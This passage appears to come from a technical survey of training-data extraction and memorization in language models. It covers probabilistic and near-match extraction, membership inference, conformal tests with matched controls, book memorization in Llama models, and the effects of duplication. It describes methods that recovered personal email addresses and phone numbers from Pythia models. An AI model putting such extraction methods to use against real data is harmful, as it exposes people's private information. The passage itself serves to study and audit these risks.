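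Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues found a 50-token training suffix that Pythia 12B could produce by random sampling but not by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Every token in the suffix was the model's top choice except the 37th, which was its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different 37th token and never returned to the training text. Top-40 sampling, which draws each token at random from the model's 40 most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities, had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, so it would take about six attempts on average.

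### From a probability to a number of attempts

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no result with the generation probability, the probability that the model produces the exact suffix in one attempt. For a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, it is

$$p=\prod_{i=51}^{100}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

With top-40 sampling, each factor is the token's share of the total probability of the top 40, or zero if the token is not among them. One pass of the model over the full 100 tokens gives every factor without generating any text, so the measurement takes no more compute than a greedy run. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues checked the calculation on 250 Wikipedia texts by generating 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed success rates matched the calculated ones.

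An attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To succeed at least once with confidence $q$, an attacker needs

$$1-(1-p)^n\ge q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a generation probability of 0.00001 and a confidence of 90%, the numerator is $\ln 0.1=-2.303$ and the denominator is $\ln 0.99999=-0.00001$, which gives about 230,000 attempts. The table adds two other cases. Its second column is the typical probability of each token, the 50th root of $p$.

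| Generation probability | Typical token probability | Attempts for 50% confidence | Attempts for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.162 | 0.96 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.87 | 693 | 2,302 |
| 0.00001 | 0.79 | 69,315 | 230,258 |

Small changes in token probability greatly change the number of attempts because the probabilities of 50 tokens are multiplied together. Papers call this measure $(n,p)$-discoverable extraction, where $p$ is the confidence, written $q$ here. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that do not generate text from left to right, multiplying each token's probability at the step where the model fills it in.

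Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues compared the two measures on the Enron emails. Pythia 2.8B had a greedy rate of 1.3%, but 4.4% of the emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts. That share was far lower for emails the model had not trained on. With no limit on attempts, the rate was 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the greedy rate was 3.07% and the unlimited rate was 16.07%. The unlimited rates have little practical meaning because they include any suffix whose tokens are all in the top 40, however unlikely the whole suffix is. Even 500,000 attempts require generating 25 million tokens for a single email.

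A greedy rate can also overstate what ordinary users will see, because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, while most products sample. If a text counts as extracted only when it has a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 169 sampled attempts per email to match its greedy rate. If a 50% chance is enough, it needs more than 17.

The greedy rate can rank two models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B on these emails, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate for every number of attempts at the same confidence.

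The right number of attempts depends on the purpose. An attacker looking for a credit card number can test each guess elsewhere, so even a small chance that the model generates the right one is a risk. An attacker who can't recognize the right answer gains much less from 230,000 outputs. A developer can limit the number of queries, which protects texts that need many attempts but not those that appear within the first few.

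### Counting near matches

An exact-match test fails if a single comma is different. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, a version that differed from the training text only in the spacing around a dash had a probability of 0.777 under Llama 2 70B, yet the passage failed Cooper and colleagues' test for exact extraction. They therefore also measure the total probability of all continuations within a few edits of the true suffix $s$:

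$$p_{\text{near}}=\sum_{y:\,d(y,s)\le 5}p(y\mid\text{prefix})$$

Here $d$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A simpler measure, the Hamming distance, counts the positions where the tokens differ. If a model adds one token at the start and then continues correctly, nearly every position may differ, but the Levenshtein distance is 2 (deleting the added token and inserting the last token, which no longer fit).

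Computing this sum exactly is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix, and five edits allow far more. A tester can instead estimate the sum by sampling continuations and counting the near matches. If the true total is 0.001, the tester needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one near match. With 100,000 samples, the tester would expect about 100, which gives a standard error of around 10% of the estimate. Drawing that many samples is practical for one passage but not for thousands.

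Cooper and colleagues adapted beam search, a method that follows several promising continuations at once:

1. Extend the prefix with each of the model's 40 most likely next tokens, and keep the 20 most probable results.
2. Extend each of these with its own 40 most likely tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and again keep the best 20.
3. Repeat until the last token, then keep all 800 candidates.
4. Add up the exact probabilities of the candidates within five edits of the true suffix.

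The sum is a lower bound because the search may have missed other near matches. Computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one *Gatsby* passage under Llama 2 7B, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples. A variant saves more computation by dropping any candidate that already has too many edits to qualify.

The search works because a probable continuation must consist mostly of the model's top choices. A token that is not the top choice has a probability of at most 0.5, so ten such tokens would bring the continuation's probability below 0.001. A 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001 can therefore contain at most nine of them. The search is more likely to miss a text when the probability is spread over many variants of it.

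The table shows the extraction rates for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data. In the second row, a sequence counts as extracted if its probability under top-40 sampling is at least 0.001.

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing both edits and more attempts raises the extraction rate to about four times the standard rate, and the 2.57% figure is a lower bound. Allowing edits matters at least as much as allowing more attempts. For half of the sequences extracted from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the exact wording contributed less than 0.03% of the probability, so a tester who looked only for exact copies would miss most of these sequences.

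How many errors to tolerate depends on the text. Five edits in 50 tokens still leave a recognizable copy of a paragraph, but a phone number with two wrong digits is useless to an attacker. For names, numbers and passwords, the tester should require an exact match on the sensitive part.

### Membership inference and extraction on the same models

A text can be easy to identify as a member but almost impossible to extract, because membership inference depends on how much training changed the text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is afterwards. Suppose training lowers the average loss on a 50-token suffix from 2.60 to 2.54, the same drop as in the ferry sentence example. LiRA may detect this if the loss varies little between training runs. The drop makes the suffix $e^{50\times 0.06}$, or about 20, times as likely, but its generation probability only rises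 from about $3.5\times10^{-57}$ to $7\times10^{-56}$, so the model will practically never produce it.

Hayes and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores in their 140-million-parameter model. For each text, they computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with the true next 50. The easiest member to extract had a probability of about 0.00001, the case worked out above, so extracting it with 90% confidence would take about 230,000 attempts. (They report its negative log-probability as about 5, which fits that number of attempts only if the logarithm is in base 10.) None of the members LiRA identified most confidently could be extracted in a realistic number of attempts.

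Hayes and colleagues conclude that the two attacks are uncorrelated and pick up different signals of memorization. This experiment is not enough to show that the attacks are uncorrelated. All 1,000 texts had very high LiRA scores, so we cannot tell whether texts with low scores are even harder to extract. The model was also small, and small models reproduce less text. The experiment does show that a high membership score is not a sign that a text can be extracted.

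Morris and colleagues found the same pattern with a much weaker membership attack. They compared the plain loss attack with greedy extraction from 32-token prefixes on their 64-token training sequences, with all duplicates removed. In some cases the loss attack had an F1 score of 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero. They add that the membership score was higher than the extraction rate in every case. This is partly because guessing gives an F1 score of about 0.5 but an extraction rate of about zero.

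*Leak It* found that sampling from Pythia models can recover personal details even when it adds little to membership inference. On MIMIR's lightly filtered texts, adding the best membership score based on sampled output to a blind classifier raised the AUC by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024. The extraction experiment used 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number, gave the model the text just before it, and sampled 32 continuations. Pythia-6.9B produced the exact address or number for 83 documents (16.6%), excluding cases where it also did so after an unrelated prefix. The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. It was 35.8% when the prefix was code, markup or configuration text, and 12.1% when it was prose.

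The unrelated prefix rules out addresses that the model produces in any context, but not those that could be inferred from a person's name and employer in the real prefix, so some of the 83 may not be memorized. The two experiments also used different documents, and a stronger membership attack such as LiRA might have found a signal where sampling did not. Still, an auditor who relied only on the near-zero gain in AUC would have missed these disclosures.

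### Using membership scores to filter extracted text

An attacker without the training text needs a way to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Carlini and colleagues used membership scores for this in their attack on GPT-2. Al Sahili and colleagues tested how much the newer scores help when the prefix is known. They used 1,000 texts from the extraction benchmark, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and had GPT-Neo 1.3B generate 20 candidate suffixes per prefix.

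The first task was to choose the true suffix from the candidates. Taking the candidate with the highest probability was correct for 50.8% of prefixes, and the best of ten other scores was correct for 51.0%. The choice of score made almost no difference on larger models either, although the success rate rose to 70.6% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. If the true suffix is among the candidates, it is probably the one with the highest probability.

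The second task was to decide whether to trust the chosen candidate. Here the scores differed more.

| Score | AUC | Correct suffixes accepted at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| S-ReCaLL | 0.879 | 40.9% |
| Min-K% | 0.839 | 38.3% |
| Probability of the suffix | 0.826 | 37.2% |
| ReCaLL | 0.688 | 16.5% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.557 | 6.5% |

Al Sahili and colleagues introduce S-ReCaLL, which compares the suffix's log-probability with and without the true prefix before it. A memorized suffix should become much more likely when the model is given the right prefix. ReCaLL and Min-K%++, two of the strongest attacks on the WikiMIA benchmark, did worse in this setting than the plain probability.

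These AUCs are much higher than those of the same kinds of attack on the Pile, but the task is easier because the negatives are the model's own wrong guesses, not real texts from the same source as the members. Word choice alone does not explain the result, because on a larger set of 15,000 texts a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.642, while S-ReCaLL had 0.875.

As with a membership flag, the share of accepted suffixes that are real training text depends on the prior, here the share of all guesses that are correct. In this benchmark, about 508 in 1,000 guesses are correct. At a 5% false-positive rate, S-ReCaLL accepts about 208 correct suffixes and 25 wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted suffixes are real training text. Using only the probability gives 88%. If 2% of the guesses were correct, which is closer to the rates on ordinary text, the same error rates would give 8 correct suffixes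 out of 57 accepted, or 14%.

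## Telling memorized text from predictable text

When a model produces the true continuation of a training text, it may have memorized the text or predicted the words as well as it would in any similar text. Results on training texts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers can do so by running the same procedure on comparable texts that the model cannot have memorized and comparing the results.

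### The case against extraction as evidence

Morris and colleagues also ran their greedy extraction test on 10,000 unseen sequences of the same kind as their deduplicated training sequences. When the training set was very small, a 32-token prefix was enough to extract every training sequence. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell and then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for unseen sequences. They conclude that, with enough deduplicated data, generalization explains all successful extraction.

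In a second experiment, reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and found 151,598 documents whose first 25 tokens led it to produce the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

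Many of these completions are unsurprising. One came from a genealogy site that prints the same paragraph on every page with a different surname, so deleting the page for one family left the paragraph in place for the others. Another was a standard definition of dyslexia. The researchers randomly chose a few of the targets the model still completed, searched the training data for near-duplicates, and found some for every one. When they instead deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, about 31% of the corpus, the new model completed only about 1% of the targets. Those it still completed were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

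*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the first steps of this experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many of the texts the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate, which also exist in many versions.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* replies that neither experiment removed near-duplicates of training data from its supposed non-members. A model trained on hundreds of near-copies of a paragraph has memorized it, even if one version was missing from the training data, so completing that version is a sign of memorization rather than a counterexample.

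This reply answers the 40% figure better than it answers Morris and colleagues' result. Near-duplicates could explain why their models completed some unseen sequences, so generalization may not account for every match. But the models did equally well on sequences they had trained on, so training on the exact sequence did not visibly raise the extraction rate. Most of these models had under 20 million parameters, though, and larger models memorize more.

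An exact completion can show that a model learned a text without showing that its training data contained a clean copy, or even a near-duplicate. In another experiment, the researchers who deleted the training texts fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of a recent text of about 250 tokens. Even when every second token was replaced by a random one, a model with half a billion parameters learned to produce the original exactly. With a limit of a few edits, none of these copies would count as near-duplicates.

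### Prompts that give the answer away

The prompt can also produce a match without any memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* asked the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and on 70.6% of 3,000 newer ones. A study that tested only the training passages would have reported a 70% extraction rate, even though the model was repeating text from its prompt.

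They found the same problem with a published method that searches for a prompt shorter than the target text and counts success as evidence of memorization. Using a slightly relaxed success criterion, they found a 14-token prompt that led Llama 2 13B to a famous 17-token Wayne Gretzky quotation. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The second prompt contained several words of the remark.

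Cooper and colleagues recommend checking extraction tests by running them on held-out text, where any match is a false positive. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* turns this check into a formal test with a chosen false-positive rate.

### The conformal test

The test ranks a text's score among the scores of known non-members, called controls:

1. Choose the model, the prompts, the decoding method, the score and the acceptable false-positive rate $\alpha$ before looking at any results. The score is usually the generation probability of the true suffix.
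2. Draw $N$ controls in the same way as the candidate texts, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length.
3. Compute the score of every control and of the candidate.
4. Compute the candidate's p-value:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

5. Claim that the model memorized the candidate if $\hat p\le\alpha$.

Suppose there are 99 controls, and their six highest generation probabilities are 0.02, 0.004, 0.0009, 0.0002, 0.00003 and 0.00001. The table shows the result for three candidates.

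| Candidate's generation probability | Controls at or above it | p-value | Claim at 5%? | Claim at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 0.0005 | 3 | 0.04 | yes | no |
| 0.00002 | 5 | 0.06 | no | no |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, a candidate has to exceed the fifth-highest control score, 0.00003. At 1%, it has to exceed the highest, 0.02. A test at 0.1% would need at least 999 controls, because with 99 the p-value can't be lower than 0.01.

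If the candidate is a non-member drawn in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places lead to a claim of membership at the 5% level, so the probability of a false claim is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of scores.

The rank test for randomly chosen markers uses the same reasoning, but its controls come from a random draw. Here, the tester has to find controls interchangeable with the candidate, and can't tell from the calculation whether they are.

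If the controls are harder to predict than the candidate would be without memorization, the threshold is too low and false claims of memorization are more common than the stated error rate. If some controls were in the training data, they can instead raise the threshold and cause the test to miss real memorization.

The guarantee is also an average over possible samples of controls. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and a guaranteed false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true rate for a particular sample would usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so false claims add up when someone tests many texts. A candidate that fails the test may still be a member, and the model may even have memorized it in a way that this prompt doesn't reveal.

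### Wikipedia passages from before and after the cutoff

The researchers applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Every prompt was 50 tokens long, and the suffix was either 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
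|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The first row is the standard extraction rate. The false-positive floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee for a test that treats every exact match as memorization. For 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls, so the floor is (91 + 1)/5,001, or 1.84%. This is 24% of the members' rate, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction can be accounted for by the rate at which the model matches text it had not seen. The comparison doesn't identify which matches belong to that quarter.

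For 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 members and one control. That control accounts for the entire 0.04% floor, and it turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. An exact 50-token match is therefore much stronger evidence of memorization than a 10-token match, although it happens a tenth as often.

The last two rows use the generation probability instead of a single greedy run. Many 10-token suffixes are easy to guess, so a member's suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold is below one in 100,000. More members pass the test with the longer suffix, so it reveals more memorization even though the model reproduces it less often.

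These results also show that a few bad controls can greatly change the estimate. The researchers found 12 controls that contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorized members from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest possible false-positive rate, about 0.02%. At that rate, the threshold is the highest control score, so a single memorized passage among the controls can raise it above the scores of most members that would otherwise be detected.

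The experiment splits text by date, which carries the usual risk that newer topics are harder to predict. If they are, the 1.84% floor is too low, and the model predicted more than a quarter of the 10-token matches without having memorized them. The 50-token result is less affected, because the dates are close together and a small difference in predictability is unlikely to explain 37 exact matches against one.

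A further run sampled from the whole vocabulary and left out the 12 bad controls. For 50-token suffixes at a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, the estimated share of memorized passages was 2.74% for OLMo 2 7B, 3.68% for 13B and 3.70% for 32B. The two larger models have nearly the same rate at this threshold, but at looser thresholds the 32B model memorized measurably more.

### Four books and their matched controls

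Someone measuring how much of one particular novel a model has memorized has no population to sample from, so the researchers compare the novel with a newer one by the same author. They used four books from Books3, a collection of e-books in Llama's training data, and four published after Llama 3.1's cutoff. The Brown and Collins pairs each come from a single series.

They moved a window through each book, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and computed the probability of the next 50, the suffix. The threshold for a book is the highest probability in its control, rounded up to the next power of ten. Before setting the threshold, they removed passages in the control that quoted older text. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for instance, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has certainly seen. The table shows, for Llama 3.1 70B, the share of each book's characters that fall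 in at least one suffix with a probability above the threshold.

| Author | Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Brown | *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% |
| Suzanne Collins | *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% |
| Ta-Nehisi Coates | *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% |
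| Joseph Finder | *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | almost none |

These thresholds are very small because they apply to whole suffixes. A suffix with a probability of $10^{-21}$ has a typical token probability of 0.38, and one with a probability of $10^{-27}$ has a typical token probability of 0.29. In a new novel by Dan Brown, the model's typical token probability never exceeded about 0.38 on any 50-token passage of Brown's own new prose. It exceeded that level in passages covering two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*.

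Only one window of *Killer Instinct* passed its threshold, although the book was in the training data, so a negative result is weak evidence that a developer didn't use a book. The same result makes the other three more convincing. *Killer Instinct* is 19 years older than its control, so if older books scored higher simply because the model predicts text from their period better, it should have scored higher too.

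This method does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate, because the windows overlap and so are not independent draws, and the threshold is just the highest value in one book. Another control book might have given a somewhat different threshold. A famous novel's characters and plot are also described all over the web, which could make even unmemorized passages easier to predict. However, the exact threshold matters less than it might seem. When the researchers made each threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* still exceeded it.

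The result is strong evidence that the weights hold much of these books' text. It doesn't show which copy the model learned from, but reviews and quotations are unlikely to contain two-thirds of a novel.

### Memorized and extractable are different claims

A passage can pass the threshold and still be too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of outputs. If a suffix has a probability of $10^{-21}$, the formula for repeated attempts gives about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of generating it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

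*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore proposes two conditions for calling a text extractable. The text's probability must exceed the threshold from a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must produce the text with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. The table applies these conditions to *The Da Vinci Code*, with 95% confidence and a limit of 100,000 attempts.

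| Share of the book | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Above the memorization threshold | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Extractable within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% | 18.7% |

More than half of the book is thus memorized but out of reach of ordinary sampling. (Allowing edits should never lower a share. The 51.5% is lower only because the near-match method computes a minimum, which misses much of the probability when a passage is very unlikely.)

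Whether a passage counts as extractable also depends on how the attacker generates text. Beam search, using about as much compute as 20 samples, produced exact or near copies of passages covering 17.1% of the book. Some of these, covering 2.3% of the book, would not have appeared within 100,000 random samples. But the search returns 800 continuations for each prompt, and an attacker without the book would have to work out which one is right. Taking only the most probable continuation for each prompt recovered 13.6% of the book.

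The 68.5% figure is relevant to whether a model's weights contain a book, and the 12.3% figure to how much of the book users could get out of the model. Reporting only the 68.5% could lead readers to think that anyone can print out most of the novel, while reporting only the 12.3% understates how much the model holds.

### When there is no matched control

Some texts have no good control. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, and the existing ones are probably all in the training data. The researchers suggest using a broader set of unseen texts, such as recent mysteries by other writers or varied English prose, and disclosing this with the result. They also suggest a stricter option, applying the highest threshold from several control books to every book. In their tests that was $10^{-21}$, so only *The Da Vinci Code* kept its original threshold.

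A broader set works only if it includes text at least as predictable as the candidate. In the retraining experiment, one of the sequences the model could still complete after it was deleted from the training data came from a website that lists the phase of the moon for every date, including one in 2051. A model can continue such a page by following the pattern, and its score would easily pass a threshold based on novels. Pages from the same site for dates missing from the training data would be suitable controls, provided the tester also checks that the model can't fill them in from neighbouring pages.

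Thresholds don't carry over between models either. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the same control gave a threshold of $10^{-24}$ with Llama 3.1 70B and $10^{-36}$ with the 8-billion-parameter version. Using the larger model's threshold on the smaller one would have hidden some of its memorization, and using the smaller model's threshold on the larger one would have produced false claims of memorization. A tester who changes the model, the prompt length or the decoding method has to score the controls again.

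## How repetition and training safeguards change what can be extracted

Llama 3.1 70B memorized about two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*, although both novels were in its training data. One likely reason is that passages from the more famous book appear many more times on the web. Developers can reduce repetition in the training data or limit what a model learns from repeated text.

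### Why one pass is not one exposure

A model that makes a single pass over a corpus still trains repeatedly on passages that recur in it. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists the usual cases: web templates, announcements, quotations, copied code and segments kept from one version of a page to the next. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, reports that removing exact duplicates cut the number of documents by about 17%, to 40.21 billion. Its developers then searched for near-duplicates across 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The smallest groups of near-duplicates were mostly copies with minor formatting differences, while the largest were usually boilerplate such as disclaimers and terms and conditions.

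Most developers compare whole documents when they remove duplicates, which misses repeated passages. If 500 different news articles quote the same speech, all 500 are kept, and the model trains on the speech 500 times. According to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in 2024 that a near-duplicate can add up to 0.8 times as much memorization as an exact copy.

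Upsampling adds further copies of some documents. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that some documents appear up to seven times in a Google model's training mix, though documents from most sources appear fewer than three times. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) argues that developers have used up the high-quality public text and must now train for several epochs.

### The log-linear relations of 2022

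Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) made the first large measurement of this effect in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They prompted GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters with all but the last 50 tokens of about 500,000 sequences from the Pile, which the models had trained on, and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest. They chose the sequences so that rare and heavily repeated texts were equally represented.

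The share of extractable sequences rose log-linearly with model size, number of copies in the training data and prompt length, so multiplying any of these by a fixed factor added a fixed number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points. For the 6-billion-parameter model, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the share from 33% to 65%, about 10 points per doubling. The models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of those with 100 copies when given a 150-token prompt.

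GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different corpus, completed only about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so better general prediction does not explain these results. But these rates are a poor estimate for the corpus as a whole, because the sample contained so much repeated text. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences, the largest model reproduced the ending of 7%, the smallest 4%, and the largest GPT-2 model 2%.

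The slopes also do not carry over to other models. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. OPT's developers had deduplicated their corpus, which also overlapped only partly with the Pile, so Carlini, Lee and colleagues could not tell which difference was responsible. T5, a family of models trained to fill in gaps, memorized sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than those with 159 to 196, because most of the sequences in the less-repeated group consisted of blank space. Heavily repeated text tends to differ from rare text in many ways, so experimenters can isolate the effect of repetition only by choosing which texts to repeat.

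### Texts planted a known number of times

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this at a fairly large scale. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They searched for web documents that already contained each text, then randomly assigned it between 0 and 256 copies. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. For comparison, they trained a second set of models without the insertions.

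The table shows membership inference AUCs on passages from little-read books for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are passages randomly left out of the training data.

| Copies | Loss, 1B | Loss, 8B | Min-K%++, 8B | Loss, 8B without insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.495 |
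| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 0.545 |

The model in the last column never trained on any of the passages, so its results show how far chance can move an AUC. A single copy gives an AUC of 0.539 against 0.522, which is hardly a difference. With 64 copies, the simplest attack is almost perfect on the larger model.

Wei and colleagues call the results for single copies near-random, but comparison with a model without insertions suggests a small signal for biographies and test questions. With one copy, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.571 on biographies and 0.580 on test questions, compared with 0.500 and 0.510 for the model without insertions.

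Extraction required more copies than detection. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably change the model's loss on it. The model became noticeably more likely to reproduce 100 tokens exactly from a 50-token prompt only at 16 copies. At 16 copies, an attacker who knew the rest of a person's biography could infer a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy, but an attacker who knew only the name did much worse. For instance, the models could continue a full biography with the person's random identification number, but did not produce the number when given only the name.

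When the number of copies was fixed, the 1-billion-parameter models memorized passages from popular and little-read books about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models did only slightly better on the popular ones. This supports the idea that famous books are easier to extract mainly because more of their text is in the corpus.

Wei and colleagues found that when a text appeared the same number of times in the training data, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized it less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly all the tests. They therefore recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus. This should work for a password that occurs once, but it may not work for a famous quotation, because a larger web crawl also contains more copies of it. Dilution also requires more training, and results from two corpus sizes are not enough to predict what happens at 15 trillion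 tokens.

Six further models with 1 billion parameters each saw the planted texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization in the tests. When they came in the last quarter, more text was extractable than when the copies were spread over the whole run. In checkpoints saved during training, memorization rose while the texts were being inserted and faded afterward.

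Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training. The developer has to know which data is sensitive, and a checkpoint released partway through training could still expose that data.

### Long passages and the position of the prompt

Xu and colleagues trained models on web pages mixed with book excerpts repeated up to 128 times, then measured how much of an excerpt the models could continue exactly. The table gives the longest exact continuation of a 50-token prompt and the number of excerpts, out of 500, that reached that length.

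| Exposures | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With fewer than eight exposures to an excerpt, no model reproduced even 50 tokens of it exactly. After 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens from each of about half the excerpts.

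Substantial recall took about 64 exposures in the smallest model, 32 in the middle one and 16 in the largest. Xu and colleagues suggest, based on this trend, that a 70-billion-parameter model might memorize text after two or three exposures. A power law fitted to the smallest and largest models gives an estimate closer to four, but three model sizes are too few to support either estimate. All three models were also trained on only 83 billion tokens, and a longer run would probably require more exposures because of the dilution effect.

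These results depend on where the prompt starts. Every excerpt began at the first token of the training window, the stretch of 8,192 tokens that the model processed at once. When the prompt started 64 or 128 tokens into the window, recall fell sharply, even for excerpts with 128 exposures. Longer prompts recovered only part of the loss, and the 8-billion-parameter model did no better at these positions than the 3-billion-parameter one. Hiding the marker that opens each document barely changed recall for prompts from the start of the window, so the opening words themselves seem to trigger the recall.

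A prompt's position in the window may also explain an apparent conflict with the 2022 results on prompt length. At the start of the window, short prompts worked best for the two smaller models. Further in, longer prompts helped, as they did for GPT-Neo in the 2022 results. Carlini, Lee and colleagues chose their sequences by length and number of copies, so most of their prompts probably came from the middle of a window.

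An auditor who prompts only with passages from the middle of documents can therefore miss text that the model would recite from the opening. Testing only the openings overstates what a user gets by quoting a later passage. It is better to test several starting points and report them separately. If the training order is available, the auditor can also look up where each text fell in its training window, since developers often pack several documents into one window. In this experiment, every copy of an excerpt had the same position. The effect may be weaker for ordinary duplicates, such as a quotation that appears on many websites, because their positions usually differ.

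### Removing duplicates

Deduplication directly reduces how often a model is trained on the same text. It can remove identical documents, documents that share most of their short word sequences, or repeated passages within documents.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the original C4 web corpus and on deduplicated versions. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original, the model trained on the original reproduced 3.6%, and the model trained without repeated 50-token strings reproduced 1.2%. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies, probably because deduplication had missed many variants of the most common texts. Lee and colleagues (2022), who trained these models, found a larger effect, with removal of repeated strings cutting verbatim memorization about tenfold, according to *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

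Neither figure covers facts that many pages state in different words. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. An attacker who knew all the other details could pick out the missing one 89% of the time, down from 100%. But an attacker with only the person's name did better against this model than against the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies with many versions. Different wordings of a fact seem to make it easier to retrieve from a new prompt.

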